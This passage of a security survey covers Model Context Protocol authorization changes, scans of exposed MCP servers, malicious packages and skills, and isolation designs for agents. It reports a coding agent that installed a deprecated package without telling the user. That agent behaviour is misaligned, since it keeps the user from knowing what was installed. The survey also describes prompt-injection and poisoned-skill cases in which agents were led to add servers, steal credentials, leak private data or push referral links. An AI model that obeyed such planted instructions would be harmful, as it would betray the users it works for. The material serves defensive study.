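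The revision of November 25, 2025 introduced an alternative, the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's developer publishes a short file on a website, and the address of the file becomes the client ID. A file for an imaginary chat app might look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://chat.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Chat",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://chat.example/callback"]
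}
```

When the app asks for a login, the login service fetches the file and checks that it lists the requested return address. An attacker can copy the name "Example Chat" into a file on another website, but can't add an address to the file at `chat.example`. As with SPF, anyone with a domain can take part, so the change keeps most of the old system's openness.

The document proves little beyond control of a web address. An attacker can register a domain that resembles the real one. A desktop app usually receives its authorization code at `localhost`, the user's own computer, and another program there could claim to be the same app. The login service also has to fetch an address that a stranger supplies. The MCP guidance warns that an attacker could use this to make the service send requests to private systems on its own network.

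The designers initially kept open registration because removing it at once would have stopped old login services from working with new clients. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that they deprecated it in July 2026. The deprecation begins a notice period of at least twelve months.

### July 2026: checking who issued a login response

The July 28, 2026 revision mostly changed how MCP clients and servers communicate, but it also tightened authorization. One of its smaller changes addresses the mix-up attack, in which a client confuses one login service with another. An MCP client can connect to many servers, each with its own login service, and an attacker may run one of them. Duende Software (2026), which makes login software, concedes that a client with several login services may sound unusual.

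The attack begins when a user connects her chat app to the attacker's MCP server. The app opens the attacker's login page, which redirects her browser to her employer's real login service. She sees a genuine page and approves. The employer's service returns a one-time code to the app, but the app still has the login recorded as one with the attacker's service, so it sends the code and its PKCE secret to the attacker, who can redeem both at the employer's service.

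Under the July rules, the app records which login service it expects before it opens the browser. Login services should add their own identifier, called the issuer, to each response. If the identifier doesn't match the app's record, the app must stop before it sends the code anywhere.

OAuth has another defence, in which the client uses a different return address for each login service. The proposal behind the new rule, on the Model Context Protocol site, rejects this because it is incompatible with client identity documents. The check the designers chose also has a gap, because login services are not yet required to include their identifiers. If a service neither includes its identifier nor indicates that it will, the client continues with the login. The designers expect to make the identifier compulsory in a future revision.

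The July revision also requires clients to store their credentials separately for each login service and never to use one service's credentials at another. It removed sessions as well. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*, servers built with affected versions of the Python SDK let anyone who learned a session's identifier send messages in that session, even if the request carried a different user's token. Servers that need to remember a user's earlier requests now issue their own identifiers, and must not treat having one as proof of identity. A2A's conversations have a weakness very similar to the one in the SDK's sessions.

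Few clients were ready for the issuer check. *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026), by the API company Zuplo, found that as of July 31, only version 2.0.0 of the Python SDK performed the check among the clients it compared.

### Is OAuth compulsory?

Some reports say that MCP requires authorization. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, claims that the November 2025 revision had already made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for MCP servers on the web. This contradicts the official Model Context Protocol site, where the requirements on the authorization page begin with the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". The draft for the next revision still had that sentence at the end of October 2026.

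The rules on the MCP specification's authorization page apply only to developers who choose to support authorization, although dozens of them use the word MUST. A remote server that accepts every caller therefore complies with the specification, as does a local server that takes its credentials from the computer's settings, which the page recommends. A remote server with a private login scheme departs only from a recommendation (SHOULD), but a server that adopts MCP's OAuth rules and then accepts tokens for other services breaks a requirement (MUST).

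The designers could have made a login the default without forcing it on public services, for example by requiring developers to declare a server public before it accepts callers without a token. A developer who forgot to set up a login would then notice immediately, because the server would refuse everyone. Under the present rules, the server works without a login, so the developer may not notice the mistake.

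The designers also postponed several protections in the login process. The dates of the underlying OAuth documents help show which delays were excusable.

| Protection | IETF publication | First MCP rule |
|---|---|---|
| PKCE | 2015 | March 2025 |
| A token request that names one server | 2020 | June 2025 |
| A login response that names its issuer | 2022 | July 2026 |
| A server document that names its login service | April 2025 | June 2025 |
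| Client identity documents | Still a draft in July 2026 | November 2025 |

The claim of deferral fits token binding and the issuer check best. Both existed before work on MCP began, but MCP adopted token binding seven months after its launch and the issuer check 20 months after. The claim hardly fits the last two rows, where MCP adopted new OAuth work quickly or before the IETF had finished it. Tabata says that the July 2026 refinements introduced no fundamentally new concepts, but clarified how established practice applies to MCP. This is reassuring about the quality of the remedies, but it also means that most of the July rules could have come sooner.

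### When a hostile server chooses the login service

Discovery, the second step of the login, makes a client follow addresses from a server it may have no reason to trust. In OpenCode, a widely used coding agent, a hostile MCP server could hide a command in the address of its login page. On Windows, OpenCode passed the address to a program that ran the command on the developer's computer. MCP's security guidance forbids opening addresses this way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), the company behind OpenCode fixed the flaw in September 2026 but considered malicious MCP servers "outside their threat model".

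MCP's official Python SDK had a more general flaw in the same step. Clients built with it got the login address from the MCP server and didn't always verify it. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains that a hostile server could either name a login service that the attacker ran or supply login details that named the real service but sent the credentials to the attacker.

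In either case, the client sent the attacker its one-time code, its PKCE secret and its client secret, a long-lived password that identifies the application. The attacker could then obtain a valid token from the real login service. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test. Where a person had to approve the login, they saw the genuine page and had no reason to be suspicious. Programs that log in unattended needed no approval, and the maintainers rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 for these programs, compared with 6.5 for logins that a person had to approve.

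The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, including the version that Zuplo had credited with an issuer check. According to MCP's rules, this check offers no protection if the client took the expected issuer from an unvalidated source, which probably explains why it was not enough. A write-up by felixbillieres, public by March 2026, had already described the problem, in which an MCP SDK failed to confirm that login details belonged to the service they named.

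The maintainers added the missing checks in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, whose release notes are dated September 7. A corrected client works out which login service to expect before fetching any details, and refuses details that name another. But for two of the SDK's modules for unattended logins, according to the official advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the right login service. Another, older module lacks this setting, so developers have to replace it. Registrations that a client saved before the upgrade also remain unprotected until someone deletes them.

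The maintainers left the new setting optional, so unattended programs without it can still log in. This fits the aim of the July revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) says should let the protocol evolve "without breaking what you've built", but it leaves those programs exposed until their developers act. Version 1.30.0 warns about the missing setting, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. A developer could therefore install the fix, see no error, and continue to send credentials wherever a hostile server directed them.

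## What scans of live MCP servers found, 2025–2026

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so several teams have scanned the internet since mid-2025 to find out how many servers require a login. They found thousands of remote servers that let anyone list their tools.

### The first count

In July 2025, the security company Knostic reported 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the researchers checked 119 of them by hand and that all 119 listed their tools without a login.

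Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* later reported that none of the 1,862 servers required authentication. This extrapolates from the 119 servers the researchers checked, none of which required it. The extrapolation is reasonable if they chose the 119 at random, since in that case probably no more than about 2.5% of the 1,862 required a login.

But the result is weak evidence about MCP servers in general. Knostic found candidates through Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and sent each one the opening message of the MCP handshake without any credentials. It counted a server only if the reply contained a result instead of an error. A server that required a login would normally have returned an error, so this method would find almost only open servers.

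### Open servers, fixed keys and OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also counted servers that require a login. They searched Shodan and a similar engine, FOFA, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They tried the handshake with each and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

| What the server required | Servers | Share |
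|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A fixed key is a long password that usually keeps working until someone replaces it. Nearly 60% of the servers had some kind of login, but fewer than a third used OAuth, which MCP recommends for remote servers that support authorization.

The figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because the researchers counted each combination of IP address and port as a separate server. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they set aside 387 as duplicates, and the other groups probably contain duplicates too. Another 32 of the 1,118 required no login.

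The search engines also can't find servers on private networks and may miss those behind firewalls. This could bias the result in either direction, because a company that puts its server behind a firewall may also be careful about logins, or it may rely on the firewall and not require them.

### How many open servers expose something private

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues picked at random were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's customer database. The company had meant the server for internal use but forgot to add a login, so anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the exposure to the company. They don't say how many open servers they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from this case.

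For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from late July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz called some of the tools it found, whereas most other scanners only listed them. Of the servers reachable from the internet, about 70% listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. If that 10% all had open tool lists, about one in seven servers with an open list exposed something sensitive. One server that exposed something sensitive returned the balance of a named person's retirement account.

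Many of these servers store a password or key for the system behind them and use it for every caller, which makes them confused deputies. That system receives a valid credential and an ordinary request, so its logs show nothing suspicious.

Wiz doesn't say how many servers its percentages describe. The percentages cover cloud environments the company has data on, presumably its customers', so they may not apply to hobbyists' servers. The researchers avoided calling tools that could change or delete records, so they couldn't confirm whether those tools worked for strangers.

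A tool's name alone is weak evidence of danger. In April 2026, *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed services, counted about 90 open servers with tools named `run_command` or similar. Censys didn't call these tools, and it acknowledges that some may be dummies or may require a credential when called. It also found a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" that displayed what looked like a company's API keys. Censys concluded that this was most likely a honeypot, a decoy for attracting and studying attackers.

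In December 2025, Cruz's *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* reported roughly 1,000 open servers. A few gave AI applications access to public documentation, which needs no login. Others were far more worrying, including one that advertised tools for deleting parts of a company's running software and executing commands inside it.

Even if only a small share of open servers are dangerous, attackers can find them the same way researchers do. DShield, a SANS Institute project that collects reports of network attacks, describes unknown scanners sending the MCP handshake to servers across the internet.

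### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OAuth implementations of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each. They report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335. They confirmed each flaw by hand but stopped before taking over anyone's real account.

Flaws in how programs register with the login service affected 115 of the 119 servers, or 96.6%. In almost all of these cases, an unknown program could register any return address for the one-time code. Much as in the calendar attack, an attacker can register their own address and send the victim a login link, but here the victim still has to approve the login on a genuine page. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show the return address, so even a careful victim could have missed the attack.

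The next most common flaw was failing to require secure use of PKCE, which ties the one-time code to a secret held by the program that started the login. On 81 servers (68.1%), the login service accepted requests that left out PKCE or used a weak version that sends the secret unscrambled. Someone who intercepts the code from such a login may be able to redeem it. MCP requires clients to use PKCE, so the flaw matters mainly when a client breaks that rule or an attacker can alter its request.

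In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a server for managing documents had the PKCE flaw and also accepted unregistered return addresses. The PKCE flaw seems to add little to the attack, although they present it as essential. An attacker who writes the login link can include PKCE with their own secret and still redeem the code.

The 96.6% figure can't be applied to all OAuth servers. The 119 servers tested were about 5% of the 2,428 the researchers had found. To automate their tests, they kept only servers with open registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those were probably among the better protected.

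The MCP specification also recommended open registration until November 2025. Many developers whose servers had this flaw were therefore following the specification, though they could have restricted the return addresses. Accepting logins without PKCE is harder to excuse, because PKCE was part of MCP's first authorization rules.

Flaws are also common in ordinary OAuth services. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, who found that 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Of the providers that supported PKCE, 43% let an attacker bypass it. The two studies used different tests, but they suggest that MCP servers may be about as likely as ordinary OAuth services to have some flaw, and worse on PKCE.

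### When the hosting platform supplies the login

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found far fewer open servers by starting from registries instead of a search engine. It used the official MCP registry and Smithery, which also hosts servers. Sohail tried 179 addresses, and 76 responded. Of those, 63 required a login, seven were open, and six failed to connect properly.

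On the Smithery registry, 53 of 56 servers required a login and none was open, while in the official registry ten of 20 required a login and seven were open. Smithery puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts, so their developers don't have to build one. Chrome similarly protects cookies by default.

The evidence for this effect is thin because the sample is small and developers who care about security may be more likely to choose Smithery. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, which is probably wrong, because the earliest version record in the official registry is from September 2025, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026). Still, a platform that adds a login automatically would probably have few open servers, whatever the exact percentage.

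The login also stops outsiders from checking a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Sohail could scan only the seven open servers and found no poisoned descriptions.

### Figures that don't measure missing logins

Some widely quoted percentages count servers without OAuth, not servers without any login. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found 640 live servers in four scans during July 2026 and tested 414. Padilla reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth and at one point calls this "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may use a fixed key. The one scan that counted servers requiring no credentials found 106 among 464, or 22.8%. Padilla also left out servers that refused the handshake with a login error, so the true share of open servers was probably lower.

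*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a similarly low share of servers using OAuth, at 8.5%. Skverer's team at the security company Astrix collected 5,205 projects from GitHub and had a language model read each project's README, the file that explains how to use it. They found that 88% of servers needed credentials and 53% used fixed keys or tokens. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, so these percentages probably describe closer to 3,600 projects.

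Astrix's figure of 8.5% for OAuth use in October 2025 and Zhou and colleagues' figure of 30.45% in May 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that OAuth use rose. The Astrix team mostly examined how a server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub or a database, and didn't contact any live servers. Zhou and colleagues scanned the internet and examined how clients log in to the server. A local server that stores a GitHub token would count as using a fixed credential in the Astrix review but wouldn't appear in an internet scan.

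*Same Name, Different Server* can't settle the question either, because it searched public code for risky patterns and didn't contact any running servers. It covers 14,353 servers from a registry snapshot taken in August 2026.

### Is there a trend?

The counts of open servers appear to change dramatically over time, but most of the change comes from differences in method.

| Scan | Date | Servers counted | Share without a login |
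|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | July 2025 | 1,862 | All 119 checked, because of the method |
| Cruz | December 2025 | About 1,000 | All, by definition |
| Censys | May 2026 | Over 21,000 | All, by definition |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 464 in one scan | 22.8% |
| Wiz | July 2026 | Not stated | About 70% listed their tools |
| Sohail | Uncertain | 76 | 9.2% |

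The count of open servers in the first three rows nearly halves in five months and then grows more than twentyfold in the next five, probably because the scanners looked in different places. Cruz tested only three standard paths on each candidate address. Censys found 12,520 servers by April 28, four days after it began collecting data, and over 21,000 by May 6. Most of that increase probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed.

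Many servers also disappear quickly, so a single scan can be out of date within a week. Of the 464 that Padilla found on July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Padilla suggests that many are temporary test versions or run on developers' laptops.

The published figures can't show whether MCP's authorization revisions led more server owners to require a login. To detect a trend, one team would have to repeat the same scan months apart and include servers that require a login. Padilla's four scans used the same tool but covered only nine days, and the first drew on fewer sources.

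It's also unclear how many open servers are old. Wiz says nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the November 2024 version of MCP, which had no standard login. Censys found that only 8.3% of the open servers it found used that version, while 89.4% used the one from March 2025. The client and server agree on a version during the handshake, so each scanner may largely have recorded the version it requested. Cruz's scanner, for example, requested the November 2024 version. But a server that agrees to use the March 2025 version presumably supports it, so most of the open servers in the Censys scan were probably running software released after MCP had a standard login. If so, their owners either chose not to use the login or never noticed it was missing.

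## Malicious and vulnerable tool servers and their registries, 2025–2026

Internet scans miss local MCP servers, which have no public address. A local server can often do more harm than a remote one, because the host starts it as a program on the user's computer. Users usually get these programs from public registries, where researchers have been finding malicious ones since September 2025.

### What installing a local server means

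To install a local server, the user adds a few lines to the host's settings file. For an imaginary mail server, they might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-mail-mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host runs this command whenever it needs the server. `npx` downloads the package from npm, unless the computer already has a copy, and starts it. The `-y` option skips the download confirmation. The package's code can then read whatever the user can read, and it often has a key to an online account.

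Naming an exact version of a server in the settings gives limited protection, because the server's dependencies can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had pinned to one release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. The launcher, `uvx`, did not use the project's list of exact versions and fetched whatever PyPI offered each time it rebuilt the server. The servers on that computer could reach 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

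Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or build. It then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list of exact package versions, and their packages stayed the same through 457 launches. But when Corelight froze one of them, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, so someone has to keep checking frozen servers for security fixes.

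### OX Security's dispute with Anthropic

In April 2026, the security company OX Security claimed that MCP's official SDKs had a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* concerns the function that starts a local server by running a command from an application. If the command deletes files instead of starting a server, the function reports an error only after the files are gone.

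This matters when an outsider can choose the command. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, had a settings page that accepted such commands without a login. OX Security found over 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet. The researchers also ran commands on six companies' live services. One was Letta, whose settings page offered only remote servers. The researchers altered the request on its way to Letta's server, which then accepted a local command.

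Anthropic told OX that this was expected behaviour. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic said the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local connections and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix the problem. It had asked Anthropic either to limit the function to commands the developer had listed in advance, or to make developers turn on a setting labelled unsafe before passing it any other command.

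Anthropic has a reasonable argument about the function itself. The function is meant to start local programs, and most programming languages include one like it. The SDK can't distinguish the computer owner's commands from a stranger's, but the application can. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server, also thought OX's headline suggested a broader flaw than the researchers had found. OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is therefore much weaker evidence than its six working attacks.

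But Anthropic's point about permission covers only some of the cases. In LangFlow, a stranger's command could run without anyone's approval. In the code editor Windsurf, OX used a web page to inject instructions that made the agent add a new server to the settings file. Windsurf didn't show the user the change, and it ran the new server's command without another click.

ActiveX relied on the same two safeguards, the user's permission and the developer's judgement. Users tired of the warnings, and some developers wrongly marked their controls as safe for web pages to use. MCP is safer than ActiveX in one respect, because a web page can't normally make the host start a program, but Windsurf's flaw removed that advantage. Internet Explorer 3.0, however, blocked unsigned controls by default.

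The ActiveX precedent supports OX's view that the shared component should have the safer default. When OX published, developers had patched three of the ten product flaws it listed. Progress against cross-site request forgery was similarly slow while each website had to prevent it separately. However, a list of permitted programs would not have been enough. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had one, and OX got around it by using `npx`, which was on the list, to run a different command. The list would have to specify whole commands, which is practical for a web service with a few servers but not for a chat app whose users add their own. For those apps, the unsafe setting would at least have made developers notice the risk.

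### Smithery's hosting flaw, June 2025

Smithery runs MCP servers on its own infrastructure, so users don't have to run a stranger's code on their computers. The security company GitGuardian found that this arrangement also put thousands of servers at risk from a single mistake.

To publish a server on Smithery, a developer submitted a code repository with a file that named the folder to build from. Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the repository. Researchers named the folder above the repository and received the contents of the build account's home directory. One file held a credential for the cloud service that ran Smithery's servers. Smithery needed the credential only to store finished servers, but the credential also gave control of 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. The researchers used the credential to run a command with administrator rights on one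 server, and then recorded a client's request that contained an API key.

GitGuardian found the Smithery flaw on June 10, 2025 and reported it on June 13. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the repair on June 15. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Because Smithery controlled the servers centrally, it could repair them all within two days, but an attacker could also have reached them all at once.

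### postmark-mcp, September 2025

The npm package postmark-mcp let an agent send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. The security company Koi reported that the package's first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

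Approving each email would not have protected the user. The host could show only the recipients in the model's call, because the server added the hidden recipient after receiving the call. The server then correctly reported to the model that the email had been sent.

The package imitated a server that Postmark offered on GitHub. Postmark says it had never published that server on npm, so anyone could take the name. Birsan had exploited a similar gap when he published packages under the names of PayPal's internal ones.

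Reports of the damage vary. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were affected, assuming 1,500 downloads a week with a fifth in active use, but admitted that this was a guess. It also suggested that users had trusted the package for months. But according to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and the malicious version on September 17, and the package had 1,643 downloads in total. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions came out within about two days. Snyk published an advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), on September 26, nine days after the malicious version.

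The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him. Installed copies went on forwarding email until their users removed them.

### ClawHub, early 2026

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. A skill consists of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. People install skills from a registry much as they install MCP servers, and the agent follows them with the user's permissions.

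In *ClawHavoc*, published in early February, Koi (2026) reported checking all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. They came with instructions to first install a supposedly required program by downloading it or pasting a command into the terminal. On a Mac, this installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the skills were presented as cryptocurrency tools, and 29 had names similar to "ClawHub".

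By February 16, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to under 8%. Koi doesn't report how many people installed them, so neither figure shows how many people the attackers harmed.

ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus programs, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 still found five harmful skills available between February and May. One hid its malicious command at the start of a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file larger than many scanners will read. Another research team had exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers. In June, ClawHub added checks from the chip company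 NVIDIA. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes another problem from that month, squatting on publishers' names.

### skills.sh, August 2026

Probably the most serious later case involved skills.sh, a registry run by the web hosting company Vercel. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* explains that attackers copied real skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless while downloads accumulated. They then added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out.

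One family of malicious AI skills had been installed more than 1.7 million times, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That total can count one person many times, and Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, could not say how many people lost data. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills from their services, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand. Zenity (2026) announced its findings alongside its own scanner, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

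Screening hadn't improved much by November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on a campaign that spread altered copies of popular coding skills, one of which skills.sh still listed with three passed security audits. Each copy included a validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded the attacker's unsigned code from the same folder. As with ActiveX, the valid signature didn't make the package safe. The malware was in 487 public repositories, but 413 were copies of others, so the number of victims is again unknown.

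### What the official MCP Registry checks

MCP's maintainers opened an official registry as a preview in September 2025. It stores descriptions of servers but not their code. Each entry lists a server's name and where to find it, which may be a package on npm, PyPI or elsewhere, or a web address to connect to.

The registry mainly checks who may use a name. A publisher who logs in through GitHub can use names that begin with that account. For a name based on a domain, the publisher must prove control of the domain. If the entry points to a package, the package must contain the same server name, which stops a stranger from listing someone else's package as their own. The maintainers leave code scanning to the package registries and leave ratings and further checks to the downstream catalogues that copy the entries.

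| Remedy at npm or PyPI | Preview design of the official MCP Registry |
|---|---|
| Two-factor login | None of its own. It relies on the publisher's GitHub account or domain. |
| End of permanent tokens | Login gives a short-lived token, but domain owners keep a long-lived key. |
| Trusted publishing | Optional, through GitHub's build system |
| Signed provenance | None for entries. A package may have it at npm or PyPI. |
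| Staged publishing | None |
| Pinned versions | A package entry names one exact version, but not the versions of its dependencies. |
| Delayed updates | Left to hosts and catalogues |

The name check is stricter than npm's and would have kept the fake Postmark server from using a name based on Postmark's domain. But the developer could still have listed it under his own GitHub account, and anyone who typed `npx postmark-mcp` would have bypassed the registry. None of these remedies shows what code a remote server is running.

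The design also depends on downstream catalogues to vet servers, and many don't seem to. OX Security submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that OX had found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. Some entries pointed to expired domains, which an attacker could register to impersonate the original server.

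### Vulnerable and abandoned servers

Honest developers' mistakes may expose more users than malicious servers do. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 server repositories for flaws. Only 4.1% of the flaws the AI reported were exploitable, so its raw results were mostly false alarms. Trend Micro estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, have an exploitable flaw. Most of the flaws were well-known types, such as SQL injection.

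Of the repositories with confirmed flaws, 42.6% showed signs of AI-written code, which Trend Micro considers disproportionate. This doesn't show that AI made the code worse. Stein found that AI-assisted servers had become far more common by 2026, so the right comparison depends on when developers wrote them.

Some flaws in MCP servers will probably never be fixed. Anthropic's sample servers helped MCP spread, but the maintainers archived several of them in May 2025. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes four serious flaws that the security company Glow found in these archived servers. One is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An injected instruction can make the server start any other program, even though the user approved only browsing.

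Coding agents still install these abandoned servers. When a user asks for a GitHub server without naming a package, an agent may choose an old one whose name it learned in training. Glow studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so its findings don't show how common this is. But the packages have had over 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it without telling the user.

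The packages are also downloaded too often for their owners to remove. npm lets an owner withdraw a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, among other conditions, and the old GitHub server had 185,239. The rule helps keep other people's software from breaking suddenly, as it did when npm removed floatdrop's packages in 2018, but here it also keeps flawed code available.

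### Old attacks and instructions without code

Most attacks on agent registries used methods already seen on npm or PyPI. The fake ClawHub skills used look-alike names, as Tschacher's test packages did in 2015. The attackers on skills.sh waited for trust to build before adding harmful content, as right9ctrl did with event-stream. In September 2026, an attacker took over an account that had released legitimate versions of an OpenClaw plugin and published three malicious ones. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, the malware also gave the attacker access to users' prompts.

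Registries face a new problem with skills that contain harmful instructions but no malicious code for a scanner to find. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar, which offered financial advice to users in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links on the list. The publisher earned money from the agent's recommendations and could change them at any time without updating the skill. Another skill, letssendit, directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before the public could.

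An antivirus program has little to detect in either skill, because fetching a list and sending a payment are ordinary actions. The harm depends on whose interests the instructions serve and what the user knows about them. This difficulty is new to package registries, but AI add-ons such as Expedia's ChatGPT plugin already posed it in 2023.

The best figures on how often this happens come from OX, which examined 542,207 packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers it flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran suspicious code when installed or loaded. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 0% ran suspicious code when installed or loaded. These are shares of the components OX considered suspicious, not of all servers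 or skills. A skill is mostly text and usually runs nothing during installation, which helps explain the 0% figure.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. The antivirus company ESET classed just over 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious, or about 0.3%, and about 25,000 more as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. The malicious share in Koi's first count on ClawHub was about 36 times as high, partly because one campaign had flooded a small marketplace. Scanners that look mainly for code would also miss skills like money-radar, so a low estimate may reflect the scanning method.

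Koi caught postmark-mcp by comparing versions, but that method often won't work. OX found that 82% of the malicious components were harmful in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. And 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure, where outsiders can't inspect the code. Zenity's scanner instead runs each skill in an isolated environment and monitors what the agent does. That should catch theft that starts immediately, but a publisher can serve harmless text during the test and change it later.

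## Separating trusted from untrusted content inside an agent, 2024–2026

Registry scanners look for harmful text before an agent reads it, but they miss a good deal of it. Another approach is to assume that some harmful text will get through and limit what it can make the agent do. Browsers take this approach with the same-origin policy, which stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to build an equivalent for agents. In tests, their strictest designs stop injected text from triggering forbidden actions, but they also block or interrupt some of the work people want agents to do.

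### Why the browser's policy doesn't carry over

Browsers can apply the policy because they keep sites' pages apart, whereas a model mixes all its text together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that in the agents it studied, successive tools shared one context, with no deliberate policy for isolating them. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that an agent's software also erases the boundary between a site's own content and a third party's when it turns a web page into a single text or image.

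A host can't tell which pieces of text influenced the model's output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Once a model has read a stranger's email, the host has to treat whatever the model writes next as if the stranger might have written it.

A browser's same-origin policy gives little protection when an agent operates the browser, because the agent can copy data between sites as a person can. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. They stole data from another site through ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, so only the agent's resistance to prompt injection protected against it.

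That resistance was often weak. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents handle private information on one imitation website and then visit another that contained injected instructions. ChatGPT Atlas copied the private information to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. Data also crossed between sites without an attacker in one setup, where the researchers embedded a private page inside another site's page and asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarize everything and post the summary. The summary included the private data every time.

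### A separate environment for each app

*IsolateGPT* (2024) applies the browser's remedy fairly directly by running each app in its own environment, much as Iqbal and colleagues proposed for ChatGPT plugins.

The paper claims that isolation protects against many security problems "without loss of functionality". That is plausible for tasks that need only one app or pass simple data between apps. But text passed between apps, such as an email the user wants turned into a ticket, may still contain an instruction. Isolation also can't protect an app from malicious text in its own data.

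### A planner that never reads outside text

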